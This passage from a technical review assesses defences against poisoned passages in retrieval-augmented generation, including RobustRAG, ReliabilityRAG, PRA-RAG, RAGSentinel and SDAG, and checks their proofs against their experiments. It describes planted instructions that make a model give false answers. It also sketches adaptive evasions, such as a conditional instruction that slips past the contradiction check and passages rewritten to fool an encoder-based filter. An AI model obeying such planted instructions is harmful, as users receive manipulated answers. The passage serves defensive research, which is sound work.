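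### Token probabilities

Decoding aggregation takes the token with the highest summed probability only if that sum exceeds the second-highest by more than η. Otherwise it uses the no-retrieval token, which the model predicts without any passage. To certify a response, the program examines each token in turn. Let δ be the gap between the two highest sums computed from the benign passages alone. Each poisoned passage can shift this gap by at most 1 in either direction, so k' of them can shift it by at most k'.

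This leads to four cases:

1. If δ > η + k', the gap stays above η whatever the attacker does, and the system always takes the top token.
2. If η + k' ≥ δ > |η − k'|, the attacker may be able to push the gap below η and force the no-retrieval token, but cannot make any other token win.
3. If η − k' ≥ δ > 0, the gap can never rise above η, and the system always takes the no-retrieval token.
4. In all other cases, the attacker may be able to choose the token. The certificate fails, and τ is 0.

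In the second case, a rival token must lead by more than η to win. The attacker can give it a lead of at most k' − δ. This is less than k' − |η − k'|, which is at most η.

For one poisoned passage, the cases work out as follows.

| Gap among benign passages | Next token with η = 0 | Next token with η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| above 0, up to 1 | no guarantee | no-retrieval token |
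| above 1, up to 3 | top token | no-retrieval token |
| above 3, up to 5 | top token | either of the two |
| above 5 | top token | top token |

With η = 0, there is only one possible response, but the certificate fails if the gap is 1 or less at even one token, whereas with η = 4 it fails only in an exact tie. The improvement comes from the model's parametric knowledge, which planted passages cannot alter. In the earlier example, the six Everest passages produced a gap of 4.90 after the word "Mount". That gap guarantees "Everest" when η = 0, but when η = 4 the attacker can force the model to complete "Mount" from memory.

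The high threshold also affects the system when nobody is attacking. Each passage contributes at most 1 to a token's sum, so a gap above 4 requires at least five passages that support the same token. A fact found in only three passages cannot override the answer the model would give without them.

Certifying long answers also takes a lot of computation in the second case. Each token with two possible outcomes splits the response into two branches, and the program has to follow both. Twenty such tokens can produce about a million biographies. When there were more than about 1,000, Xiang and colleagues sometimes graded a random sample of 100 and reported the lowest grade. The full set may contain a lower grade, so these figures are estimates that may be too high, not guarantees.

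### Clean and certified scores

The table below gives percentages, with 100 questions per row. The model read ten passages separately, and in the certified columns one of the ten is poisoned. The second column shows how many questions the model answered correctly without any passages.

| Model and questions | No passages | Keywords: clean | Keywords: certified | Decoding: clean | Decoding: certified |
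|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 8 | 71 | 38 | 62 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 30 | 61 | 26 | 62 | 29 |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 2 | 64 | 34 | 61 | 31 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 10 | 56 | 31 | 53 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 2 | 56.4 | 37.8 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 24.6 | 54.2 | 37.0 | – | – |

With keywords, Mistral-7B answers 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, and 38% have a certificate. If the certificates are sound, accuracy under the best possible attack is between that 38% and the 72% measured under the two tested attacks. The results don't show whether stronger attacks would lower the upper figure or a better proof would raise the lower one.

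A model that answers without retrieved passages cannot be affected by poisoned ones, so its accuracy is a useful baseline for the certified scores. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B gets 30% right without retrieval, about the same as the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG can certify. Retrieval therefore doesn't improve the guarantee on this dataset, although it doubles accuracy when there is no attack. On RealtimeQA, where the model knows few of the answers, retrieval raises the guaranteed score from 8% to 38%. With 100 questions per row, the sampling error on a figure like 38% is nearly ten points either way, so small differences between the two rules mean little.

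The guarantees are much stronger when the model only has to pick an option. With voting, Mistral-7B reached a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 71% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. Llama-2-7B reached 78% and 69%, and GPT-3.5 reached 76.4% and 69.6%. The GPT-3.5 figures are averages over five runs because its output varies for the same input, so they are not strictly proofs about any single run.

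Raising the keyword threshold α can increase certified accuracy and lower clean accuracy. In the first version of their paper, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.3 instead of 0.2. For Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, clean accuracy was then lower, at 59%, and certified accuracy was higher, at 45%. On Natural Questions, the corresponding figures were 54% and 47%. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, since the certified scores for decoding also changed between the versions while η stayed at 0. Within the first version, though, higher thresholds also raised certified accuracy, while clean accuracy fell from 59% to as low as 52%.

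For biographies, the certified grade is the average, over 50 people, of the lowest grade an attacker could force.

| Method | Mistral-7B: clean | Mistral-7B: certified | Llama-2-7B: clean | Llama-2-7B: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 59.4 | – | 19.6 | – |
| Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Decoding, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (sampled) | 70.6 | 38.8 (sampled) |
| Decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

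Raising η from 1 to 4 lowers both models' grades by about eight points when there is no attack, but it increases the certified grade by 5.6 points for Mistral-7B and 2.8 for Llama-2-7B. The true gains may be larger because the figures for η = 1 come from samples. Mistral-7B's best certified grade, 51.2, is still below the 59.4 it gets without any passages. Llama-2-7B contains much less information about these people, and retrieval more than doubles the grade the system can guarantee.

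Parametric knowledge also determines whether a higher η helps with short questions. Xiang and colleagues found that raising η sometimes improved Mistral-7B's certified accuracy on Natural Questions when there were several poisoned passages, but not on RealtimeQA. A higher η makes it easier to list all the possible responses, but this helps little if the model fills them with wrong answers.

### Rewriting passages instead of adding them

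All the certified scores so far assume injection. Under the harsher threat, modification, the attacker rewrites k' of the original passages. In a vote, each rewritten passage can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. With A and B now counted over all k original passages, the condition becomes

A − k' > B + k', or A − B > 2k'

If the original list contained six Everest passages and four that didn't name a mountain, the vote could withstand four injected passages but only two rewritten ones. Decoding aggregation with η = 0 similarly needs a gap above 2k', because the attacker can lower one sum while raising another.

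RobustRAG runs in the same way under both threats, and only the calculation changes. The program removes each possible set of k' passages in turn, calculates τ for an injection into what remains, and keeps the lowest result. For Mistral-7B with one poisoned passage, the certified percentages were:

| Questions and rule | Injection | Modification |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 71 | 59 |
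| RealtimeQA, keywords | 38 | 28 |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 37 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 26 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 29 | 13 |

Decoding loses the most, especially on Natural Questions, where its certified accuracy falls by more than half. Xiang and colleagues state that they used α = 0.3 for this comparison, but the injection scores for keywords are identical to those in their main results, which used α = 0.2, so one of these values may be an error.

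### What a certificate leaves out

The calculation needs the reference answer and a list of passages known to be benign. Researchers have both for a test set, where they treat the Google results as clean. A live system has neither, so its users cannot know whether a particular answer belongs to the certified 38%. Certified accuracy measures the defence's performance on test questions, and it applies to real use only if the real questions and search results resemble those in the test.

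A live system that uses a vote could make a more limited check. If one option leads by more than k' votes in the retrieved list, it would also win a vote among only the benign passages in that list. The check needs no reference answer, but it cannot show that the benign passages are right.

Every certificate also depends on k', the number of poisoned passages it allows for. The system cannot tell how many of the passages it retrieves are poisoned, and an attacker who controls two websites can break a guarantee that allows for one. In the first version of the paper, with α = 0.5 and β = 5, Xiang and colleagues calculated certified accuracy for up to three poisoned passages in ten. For Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, it fell from 71% with one poisoned passage to 60% with two and 53% with three. On Natural Questions, it fell from 46% to 40% and then 27% with keyword aggregation, and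 from 34% to 18% and then 4% with decoding aggregation. With five poisoned passages, no answers could be certified.

The guarantee also depends on how the score M is calculated. A response that names both Everest and Fuji counts as correct even if the attack also succeeded, so a certified accuracy of 38% doesn't mean that the attack success rate is at most 62%. For biographies, the proof covers which texts an attacker can cause the system to produce, but GPT-3.5 grades those texts, so the scores are only as reliable as its grading.

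Other defences offer guarantees about an earlier step. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) limits how far poisoned passages can move a vector that combines the retrieved texts. *RAGSentinel* (2026) has a guarantee about which passages it filters out, provided that most are benign. *ReliabilityRAG* keeps some of its guarantees when it samples from a large set of documents. None of these guarantees that the final answer is correct, because the model still has to write it from the vector or the remaining passages.

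### Proving that one particular answer cannot appear

τ-robustness requires the answer to stay correct under attack. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, define two other properties that don't need a reference answer. An output is stable if the attacker cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker cannot turn it into one of a specified set of harmful outputs. Their threat is poisoned training data, not poisoned passages, but the method is similar to isolation. They divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token. Changing one training example can corrupt only one of the models.

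Validity can hold when stability doesn't. Suppose nine models vote on the next word, with four votes for Everest, three for K2, two for Lhotse and none for Fuji. An attacker who corrupts one model can move a vote from Everest to K2 and make K2 win. To make Fuji win, the attacker has to corrupt three models, taking two votes from Everest and one from K2. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the minimum number of models an attacker must corrupt to make any chosen word win, and they extend it to whole phrases.

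Ghitu and Wicker used the voting system to certify that an AI agent would not make specified harmful calls to its tools when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the training data. In separate tests with actual attacks, the system cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every token is slow, and Ghitu and Wicker describe this delay as an open problem. When they reduced the delay by training only part of each model, the guarantees became weaker.

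The same distinction could be useful for retrieved passages. If the benign passages gave four votes to Everest, three to K2 and none to Fuji, a single injected passage could force a tie between Everest and K2, so the ordinary voting certificate would fail. The injected passage could not make Fuji win, because Fuji would have only one vote. A designer could therefore prove that particular answers, such as a fraudulent phone number, are ruled out in some cases where the correct answer can't be guaranteed. However, the designer would have to list those answers in advance, and an attacker could choose a false answer that isn't on the list.

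## Can the system find the passages that agree?

Counting keywords protects the final answer partly by discarding information, and that loss matters little for a short answer but a lot for a biography. Three later defences look for passages that agree and build the final prompt from those. *ReliabilityRAG* compares the answers the passages lead to. PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, compares vectors representing the passages' text, and *RAGSentinel* compares the changes the passages cause inside a separate model.

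Each method has a theorem about which passages it chooses or how a vector moves. A theorem's usefulness depends on whether its conditions hold for a list of about ten passages.

### A graph of contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG* starts with isolated answers, as RobustRAG does, and drops every passage for which the model replies "I don't know". It then takes four steps:

1. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies two statements as agreeing, contradicting or neither, compares every pair of answers.
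2. The system draws a graph with one node per passage. It links two passages if the NLI model gives a probability above 0.5 that their answers contradict each other.
3. It finds the largest set of passages with no link between any two of them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. It puts the full text of those passages into one prompt, and the model answers the question.

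Seven mountain passages produce an answer. Passage 4's answer, "Mount Fuji", contradicts all six Everest answers, so the graph has six links, all to passage 4. The largest set of passages with no links between them is the six Everest passages. Differences in wording matter little, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" don't contradict each other, although the NLI model would have to treat Sagarmatha as the same mountain.

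Finding the largest set of passages that agree takes exponential time in general, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

The paper's example has five retrieved passages, two of them corrupted. Its graph has two largest sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. Passages 3 and 5 must therefore contradict each other, or all four would form a larger set, and passage 4 must contradict passage 1 or 2. Because the two sets are the same size, the system uses search rank to choose between them, and it picks {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. If the corrupted passages are 4 and 5, this choice removes both. If they were 3 and 4 and the graph were the same, the system would keep passage 3, which is poisoned, and discard passage 5, which is benign.

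The experiments don't test the argument for trusting rank, which is that search engines have spent more than two decades resisting manipulation. Google supplied the passages, but the researchers re-sorted them with a model that scores relevance, because many search snippets were cut short. They then placed the poisoned passage at a chosen rank. Their results show how the defence behaves when the poisoned passage has a given rank, but don't measure how hard it is to reach that rank.

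### The theorem at ten passages

If the NLI model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the k passages are poisoned, the largest set without contradictions is exactly the set of benign passages. The benign passages don't contradict each other, so they form a set of more than k/2. Any set that includes a poisoned passage must leave out every benign one, so it has fewer than k/2 members.

Theorem 1 allows for errors. Let ε₁ be the probability that the NLI model reports a contradiction between two benign answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between a benign and a poisoned answer. With m = k − k' benign passages, and at most a fifth of the list poisoned, the conditions are

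ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)·e·m)

Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. When k is large enough, the probability that the chosen set contains no poison is at least 1 − e^(−O(k)), so the risk of failure shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

Suppose two of ten passages are poisoned, so m = 8, and take μ = 1/4. The conditions become ε₁ < 0.031 and ε₂ < 0.23/(1 + δ). Eight benign answers form 28 pairs, so to meet the first condition the NLI model must average less than one false contradiction per question. The chosen NLI model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a test with deliberately hard examples. Those scores combine all kinds of error, so they don't show whether the model meets either condition.

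Even a model that met both limits would gain little from the theorem at this length. One step of the proof bounds the probability of too many false contradictions by

e^(−μ(m − 1)/6)

When m = 8, this is 0.75 at μ = 1/4 and above 0.55 for every permitted μ. The proof therefore does not rule out the method failing more than half the time. Another step in the proof requires k to be at least about 15 when μ = 1/4.

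A longer list improves the bound, but the condition on ε₁ then requires a more accurate NLI model. With 80 benign passages the bound falls to 0.04, but the model can report a false contradiction in at most 0.3% of pairs. A model with a fixed error rate of 5% fails the condition once there are ten or more benign passages.

The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, which matters more in practice. With m = 8 and μ = 1/4, a lone poisoned passage can join a set of six only if the NLI model fails to detect that it contradicts five benign ones. If ε₂ is 0.2 and the errors are independent, the probability for any given five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But the five benign answers say much the same thing, so if an attacker finds a wording that the model doesn't flag against one Everest answer, the model probably won't flag it against the others either. The probability is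 then closer to 0.2.

The researchers also simulated short lists. They generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.2 or 0.4, and assumed that poisoned passages never contradict each other. Poisoned passages almost never entered a largest set until there were about three in a list of ten, or seven in a list of twenty. These error rates are worse than the theorem allows. With eight benign passages and ε₁ = 0.05, the theorem requires μ to be above 0.4 and therefore ε₂ to be below 0.18. The method seems to tolerate more error than the theorem covers, although the simulations also assume that errors are independent.

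They also assume that every passage is relevant. In the search results used for the experiments, only 26% of passages for RealtimeQA questions and 31% for Natural Questions contained the correct answer word for word. A list of ten passages may therefore have about three that support the correct answer, and two poisoned passages would nearly equal them in number.

### Results with one poisoned passage

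The main experiments replaced one of ten passages with an instruction to give a false answer, repeated ten times for questions and three times for biographies. GPT-4o judged the responses to 500 Natural Questions items and graded 50 biographies from 0 to 100.

| Model and method | Questions: no attack | Questions: poison at rank 1 | Questions: poison at rank 10 | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: poison at rank 1 | Biographies: poison at rank 10 |
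|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 | 72.9 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG keywords | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Mistral-7B, *ReliabilityRAG* | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
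| GPT-4o-mini, *ReliabilityRAG* | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The biographies show the benefit of keeping whole passages. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, keyword aggregation lowers the score by about 20 points, while *ReliabilityRAG* lowers it by one. Under attack, *ReliabilityRAG*'s lead over keyword aggregation is nearly as large. Results for false statements were similar.

In all the *ReliabilityRAG* rows, poison does more harm at rank 1 than at rank 10, as the tie-breaking rule would suggest. Mistral-7B showed the opposite on RealtimeQA, with 68% accuracy when the poison was at rank 1 and 60% when it was at rank 10. The researchers suspect that this model favours text near the end of its prompt. If so, the poisoned passage must sometimes have reached the final prompt.

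Another test helps separate the effect of the contradiction check from that of the rest of the method. Again using Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the researchers randomly reversed each NLI verdict with a set probability. At 0.5, the verdicts carry no information about which answers conflict. Accuracy was still 55% with poison at rank 1 and 51% at rank 10, compared with 49% and 12% for ordinary RAG. The researchers present this as evidence that the method degrades gracefully. It also means that most of the gain at rank 10 did not come from detecting contradictions. Dropping the passages that yield no answer probably helps, and a random choice of passages leaves out the poisoned one some of the time. When the verdicts were not reversed, accuracy was 13 points higher at rank 1 and 9 points higher at rank 10.

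### Sampling from longer lists

When the list of passages is too long to search exhaustively, *ReliabilityRAG* draws small random samples of passages, favoring those ranked higher. The model answers from each sample, and the contradiction graph then links samples instead of single passages. The experiments used 50 passages and drew 20 samples of two passages each. Each passage had 0.9 times the sampling weight of the one ranked above it, so the first passage had about 10% of the total weight, the 25th about 0.8% and the 50th about 0.06%.

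A poisoned passage at the bottom of the list is therefore unlikely to appear in any sample. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% both without an attack and with poison at rank 50. It fell to 68% with poison at rank 25 and 54% with poison at rank 1. The attack success rate at rank 1 was about 22%, higher than RobustRAG's, because the top-ranked passage gets the most weight.

A further theorem covers the sampling. If poisoned passages hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of two is free of poison with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1 this is 0.81. The probability that fewer than half of 20 samples are clean is then at most

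exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.021

From this, the paper concludes that the method returns a robust answer with a probability of at least 97.86%. It calls an answer robust if the selected passages contain no poison.

The experimental results were far from this figure. A poisoned passage at rank 1 has almost exactly the weight in the example, yet it was among the selected passages for 61.4% of RealtimeQA questions. The calculation assumes that the selection step never errs when most samples are clean, and it does not account for irrelevant passages. The researchers note that filtering these out gives a poisoned passage at the top more weight among those that remain.

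### Getting past the contradiction check

The researchers designed one attack to target the NLI model. If the correct answer is Everest, the poisoned passage instructs the language model to output "Everest or Mount Fuji", which the NLI model rarely treats as contradicting "Everest". With 50 passages and the poisoned one at rank 1, the system selected the poisoned passage on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% under the ordinary attack. Accuracy was nevertheless slightly higher, at 57.8% compared with 55.2%.

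This is probably because the attack is weak. When the final prompt contains several passages that name Everest and one that says "Everest or Mount Fuji", the model often answers Everest. With poison at rank 50, ordinary RAG answered 33.4% of questions correctly under this version of the attack, compared with 9.2% under the usual instruction. *RADAR* (2026), a later defence that separates passages by cutting a graph in two, reports only marginal changes under the same attack. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the attack does little harm even to an undefended system.

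A more dangerous attack would exploit the difference between the isolated prompt and the final one. A poisoned passage could contain an instruction to answer "Everest" if it is the only passage and "Mount Fuji" otherwise. Given only that passage, the model would answer correctly, so the passage would contradict nothing and join the largest set at any rank. The final prompt would include other passages, so the model would then be under an instruction to answer "Mount Fuji".

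*ReliabilityRAG* lists this attack as a limitation but does not test it. It argues that the attack is less practical because a harmful answer has to differ from the benign sources, which exposes it to the contradiction check. This argument is weak because the check runs only on the isolated answers, where no difference appears. RobustRAG avoids this problem because its model never reads a poisoned passage together with the others.

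### The smallest ball that holds a majority

PRA-RAG looks for agreement among the retrieved passages before the language model answers. It retrieves K passages and forms every possible subset of n passages. An encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the system joins the vectors in each subset end to end into one longer vector. It measures the distance between two subsets as the angle between their vectors.

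For each subset, the system then finds how wide a ball around it must be to contain more than half of all the subsets. It selects the subset with the smallest ball and averages the vectors of the passages in it, giving more weight to passages more similar to the question. The language model answers from this average. Commercial models such as GPT-5-mini don't accept vectors, so for these models Tan and colleagues used Llama3-8B to decode the average into text.

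The method needs most of the subsets to be free of poison, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be benign. With K = 8 passages and subsets of size n = 3, there are 56 subsets. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, even though six of the eight passages are benign.

| Passages | Subset size | Poisoned passages | Clean subsets | All subsets | Clean majority? |
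|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 56 | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 56 | no |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 120 | 220 | yes |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 84 | 220 | no |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 462 | 792 | yes |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 252 | 792 | no |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 560 | 1,140 | no |

The researchers report a poisoning rate of 20% in the main tests, but with eight passages they round this down to one poisoned passage, which is also the most the guarantee can cover.

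### How far the vector can move

The theorem limits the angle between the centres of the balls that the system selects with and without an attack. If one of eight passages is poisoned, it appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, so the attacker can move at most 21 of the 56 subset vectors. The calculation uses a radius R large enough for the ball to hold 50 of these vectors. At least 29 of them, still a majority, therefore remain inside whatever the attacker does.

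The smallest majority ball under attack also holds at least 29 of the 56 subsets. Two groups of 29 out of 56 must share at least one member. The distance between the two centres is at most the sum of their distances to that member, which limits it to 2R. Finding the exact centre takes a lot of computation, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation that raises the limit to 3R.

The provable average deviation is the average of this limit over the test questions. Across six language models, three datasets and four attacks, it ranges from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. The largest possible angle between two vectors is 180 degrees, and at 90 degrees their cosine similarity is zero. A limit of 134 degrees therefore allows an attacker to replace the original centre with an unrelated one.

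Even a small limit would not certify the answer. Sentences that name different mountains can have very similar vectors, so the attacker needs only a short movement from one to the other. The theorem also applies to the centre of the ball, but the language model receives a weighted average computed afterwards.

The limit is also a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. Tan and colleagues describe it as a reliable indicator, with lower values accompanying lower attack success. Yet Vicuna-7B has by far the largest limits, and attacks on it succeeded on only 0% to 4% of questions. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the limit was just 0.95 radians under the PoisonedRAG attack, but the attack succeeded on 9% of questions. Vectors from different models may not be comparable, in which case the limits can't be compared across models either.

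Subset size creates a similar difficulty. With 12 passages, increasing the subsets from three passages to five lowered the limit for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions from 1.16 to 0.90 radians, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. But with the larger subsets, the theorem can cover only one poisoned passage instead of two.

The paper also reports limits for 20 passages with four poisoned, where the theorem doesn't apply because, with subsets of three, its formula would require the 1,151st smallest of 1,140 distances. For lists with more than 200 subsets, the system uses a random sample of 200. The proof shows that the sampled radius is unlikely to be larger than the true one. A guarantee would also have to show that the sampled radius is not too small, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove.

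### Whether poisoned passages must stand apart

Tan and colleagues say in their description of the threat that PRA-RAG does not assume a clear geometric separation between clean and poisoned passages, and that certification holds even when the passages' vectors are very close. But in an appendix they introduce a separability assumption and call it necessary. Under this assumption, some ball contains most of the clean subsets, and every subset with a poisoned passage lies outside it by some margin.

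The two statements can both be true because they support different claims. The limit on movement depends only on counting subsets, while the claim that the system selects a clean subset also requires separation. If the Fuji passage is a copy of an Everest passage with the name changed, the subsets containing it may lie in the middle of the majority ball. The limit on movement still holds, but one of the three selected passages may be poisoned. PRA-RAG's value as a filter therefore depends on the assumption in the appendix.

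The experiments suggest that the assumption sometimes fails. With Mistral-7B and one poisoned passage in eight, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 46% of Natural Questions items without a defence and on 1% with PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 62%, about the same as for ordinary RAG without an attack. When the model read the text of the three selected passages instead of their average, the attack succeeded on 9%. In many of those cases, the three passages probably still included the poisoned one, which averaging would have diluted.

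Averaging reduces accuracy on questions that need several facts. On HotpotQA, it cut the attack success rate from 11% to 3%, but accuracy under attack was 37%, compared with 41% when the model read the selected text.

None of the attacks in these tests targeted PRA-RAG. An attacker who knew the method could write many versions of a false passage and keep the one whose vector is closest to those of likely benign passages.

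### Shifts inside a second model

*RAGSentinel* also compares vectors, but tries to isolate what a passage contributes to the answer. It uses a second model, called the surrogate encoder, which is separate from the one that answers the user. The encoder processes the question alone and then the question with each passage. If h is its hidden state at the last token, just before an answer would begin, the shift caused by passage i is

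δᵢ = h(question, passage i) − h(question)

The system keeps only the dimensions of δᵢ that respond strongly to at least one passage, which leaves 189 to 318 dimensions in the published examples. It then shortens unusually long shifts so that no single passage can dominate the calculation.

All the passages are about the question's topic, and this shared topic moves the hidden state in a shared direction. To remove it, the system subtracts the average shift from each one:

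zᵢ = δᵢ − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ)/k

In the mountain example, this should remove the part of each shift that concerns mountains in general and leave a residual, zᵢ, that differs between Everest and Fuji.

Next the system finds the geometric median of the residuals, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A distant outlier shifts this median much less than it can shift an ordinary average. Each passage's score combines the distance from its residual to the median with the distance from its residual to its nearest neighbours (four when k = 10). Both are cosine distances, which depend on direction but not length. Including the neighbours helps to catch a passage whose residual points roughly towards the median but has no others close to it.

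The fifth-lowest score among ten passages sets a radius R. The system sets a cutoff between R and 2R, depending on how spread out the scores are, and removes every passage beyond it. It then passes at most five of the remaining passages to the language model, starting with the lowest score. It therefore discards at least half of a list of ten, even when no one is attacking.

### When the filter is exact

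The theorem for *RAGSentinel* guarantees that, if its conditions hold, the final prompt contains ⌈k/2⌉ passages and none of them is poisoned. The conditions include an honest majority, a tight cluster of benign residuals, and a minimum cosine distance γ between every poisoned residual and every benign one.

That minimum distance is the separation assumption, and it covers most of what a user would want the theorem to prove. The theorem assumes that a false claim leaves a geometric trace. It does not prove that the trace exists, or that no rewriting of the text can erase it, as the researchers argue in the paper's introduction. They also say explicitly that not every false passage has to be separate in the encoder's hidden states.

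The condition on the benign cluster is severe as well. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two benign residuals. The average of the benign residuals must have a length greater than

k/(k − 2k') × Δ

which is 1.25Δ for one poisoned passage in ten. Because the system subtracts the average shift, the ten residuals add up to zero. The nine benign ones must therefore add up to the exact opposite of the poisoned one, and their average is only a ninth of its length. For the condition to hold, Δ has to be less than about 9% of the length of the poisoned residual.

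In other words, the nine benign passages must affect the encoder in almost the same way. The mountain list would probably fail this condition, because six of its benign passages name Everest and the other three don't answer the question. Real lists contain even fewer useful passages.

The filter still works reasonably well when the theorem doesn't apply. In tests with Mistral-7B and one poisoned passage in ten, the filter missed 5% to 10% of the poisoned passages and removed 1% to 6% of the benign ones, before the cut to five. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS-MARCO, another set of search questions.

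The published case studies raise doubts about what the scores measure. One question asks which station broadcast an episode of a series by Max Mutchnick and David Kohan. The system removed both poisoned passages, and the model correctly answered NBC. But the passage with the best score of the ten was about an educational video on teenage love, which has nothing to do with the answer. A good score evidently means that a passage is typical of the list in some respect, not that it supports the consensus answer. The case studies also list scores as high as 3.96, although the published formula cannot give more than 2, so they must use a different scale or version.

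### Which parts of the filter matter

The researchers removed or replaced one component at a time to see what each contributes, and each time they repeated three attacks on three datasets. The figures below are averages of those nine results, in percentage points.

| Change | Average rise in attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average instead of geometric median | 5.7 |
| No shortening of long shifts | 5.4 |
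| All dimensions instead of the responsive ones | 5.3 |
| No removal of the shared topic | 4.6 |
| Fixed radius | 4.2 |

The paper identifies the geometric median as the most important part, but its lead over the other parts is a fraction of a percentage point, on samples of 100 questions. Every weakened version still performs well, with attack success rates between 7% and 17%, compared with 24% to 60% without a defence. This may be partly because the system passes on only half of the list, since even a random choice of five passages would leave out a single poisoned one half the time.

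Removing the topic matters more than how the system estimates it. With one poisoned passage, removing the topic lowered the average attack success rate across the three datasets from 10% to 6%. Estimating the topic as the average of only the benign passages lowered the rate to 5%, but a real system could not know which passages are benign.

The attack success rate stayed between 1% and 9% across four encoders, so the choice of encoder made little difference. This helps the defence's security argument, which depends on the attacker not knowing which encoder is in use.

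### Attacks designed for the filter

The attacker in the adaptive tests knew every step of *RAGSentinel* but had no access to the defender's encoder, the shifts it produced or the filter's decisions. PoisonedRAG supplied 50 false passages for each question. The attacker ran them through BGE-M3, a freely available encoder, as a stand-in for the defender's, and picked the passage most likely to get past a particular component. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

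| How the attacker picks the passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PoisonedRAG, no selection | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Closest to the geometric median | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Longest shift that escapes shortening | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Least visible in the responsive dimensions | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The selection helped the attacker by at most six points. On MS-MARCO, RobustRAG had lower attack success rates (3% to 4%) than the paper's own defence, although the paper describes its defence as the strongest in all these tests.

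The attacker used BGE-M3, which is also the defender's default encoder. Unless the researchers changed that default for this test, the attacker had the right encoder, which made the test harder on the defence than the threat model requires. The test was easy in another respect, because the attacker could only choose among 50 candidates, all produced by an attack that ignores the filter. Someone with a copy of the right encoder could keep rewriting a passage until its shift matched those of the benign ones. The researchers leave attackers who can query the encoder as an open problem. The defence recommends ordinary open-source encoders, so the only secret is which one the defender chose, and an attacker could prepare a passage against several at once.

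### Stacking several consensus checks

Poison that passes one of these checks might fail the next. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested this idea with a three-layer defence, on 100 questions and the full Natural Questions collection of about 2.7 million passages. Against the standard PoisonedRAG texts, the layers together cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

The researchers then stopped putting the target question at the beginning of the poisoned texts and gave each one a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the full defence, compared with 56% with no defence. They conclude that methods which judge the retrieved set as a whole, such as consistency scores and votes between models, tend to fail together, so adding more of them does not multiply the protection. There were five poisoned documents per question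 on average, so the poisoned passages may often have been the majority, in which case a search for agreement would select them.

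## What happens if passages cannot attend to each other?

A filter that looks for agreement has to choose which passages to drop, and any poisoned passage it misses goes into the final prompt with the others. Dekel and colleagues propose Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), which keeps all k passages in one prompt but changes the attention mask so that the tokens of each passage cannot attend to any other passage. A poisoned passage can then no longer influence the answer through the benign passages, but it can still do so directly.

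### The mask

Let T be the tokens of the instruction, Bᵢ the tokens of passage i, and C the tokens of the question and the answer. The mask has an entry A(r, c) for every pair of tokens. An entry of 1 lets the token at position r attend to the token at position c, and an entry of 0 prevents it:

A(r, c) = 1 if c ≤ r and (c ∈ T, or r ∈ C, or r and c are in the same Bᵢ)

A(r, c) = 0 otherwise

As in ordinary causal attention, no token can attend to a later one. Instruction, question and answer tokens can attend to everything before them, while a passage token can attend only to the instruction and to earlier tokens of its own passage. Where the mask entry is 0, the attention weight is 0, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to one. The same mask applies in every layer.

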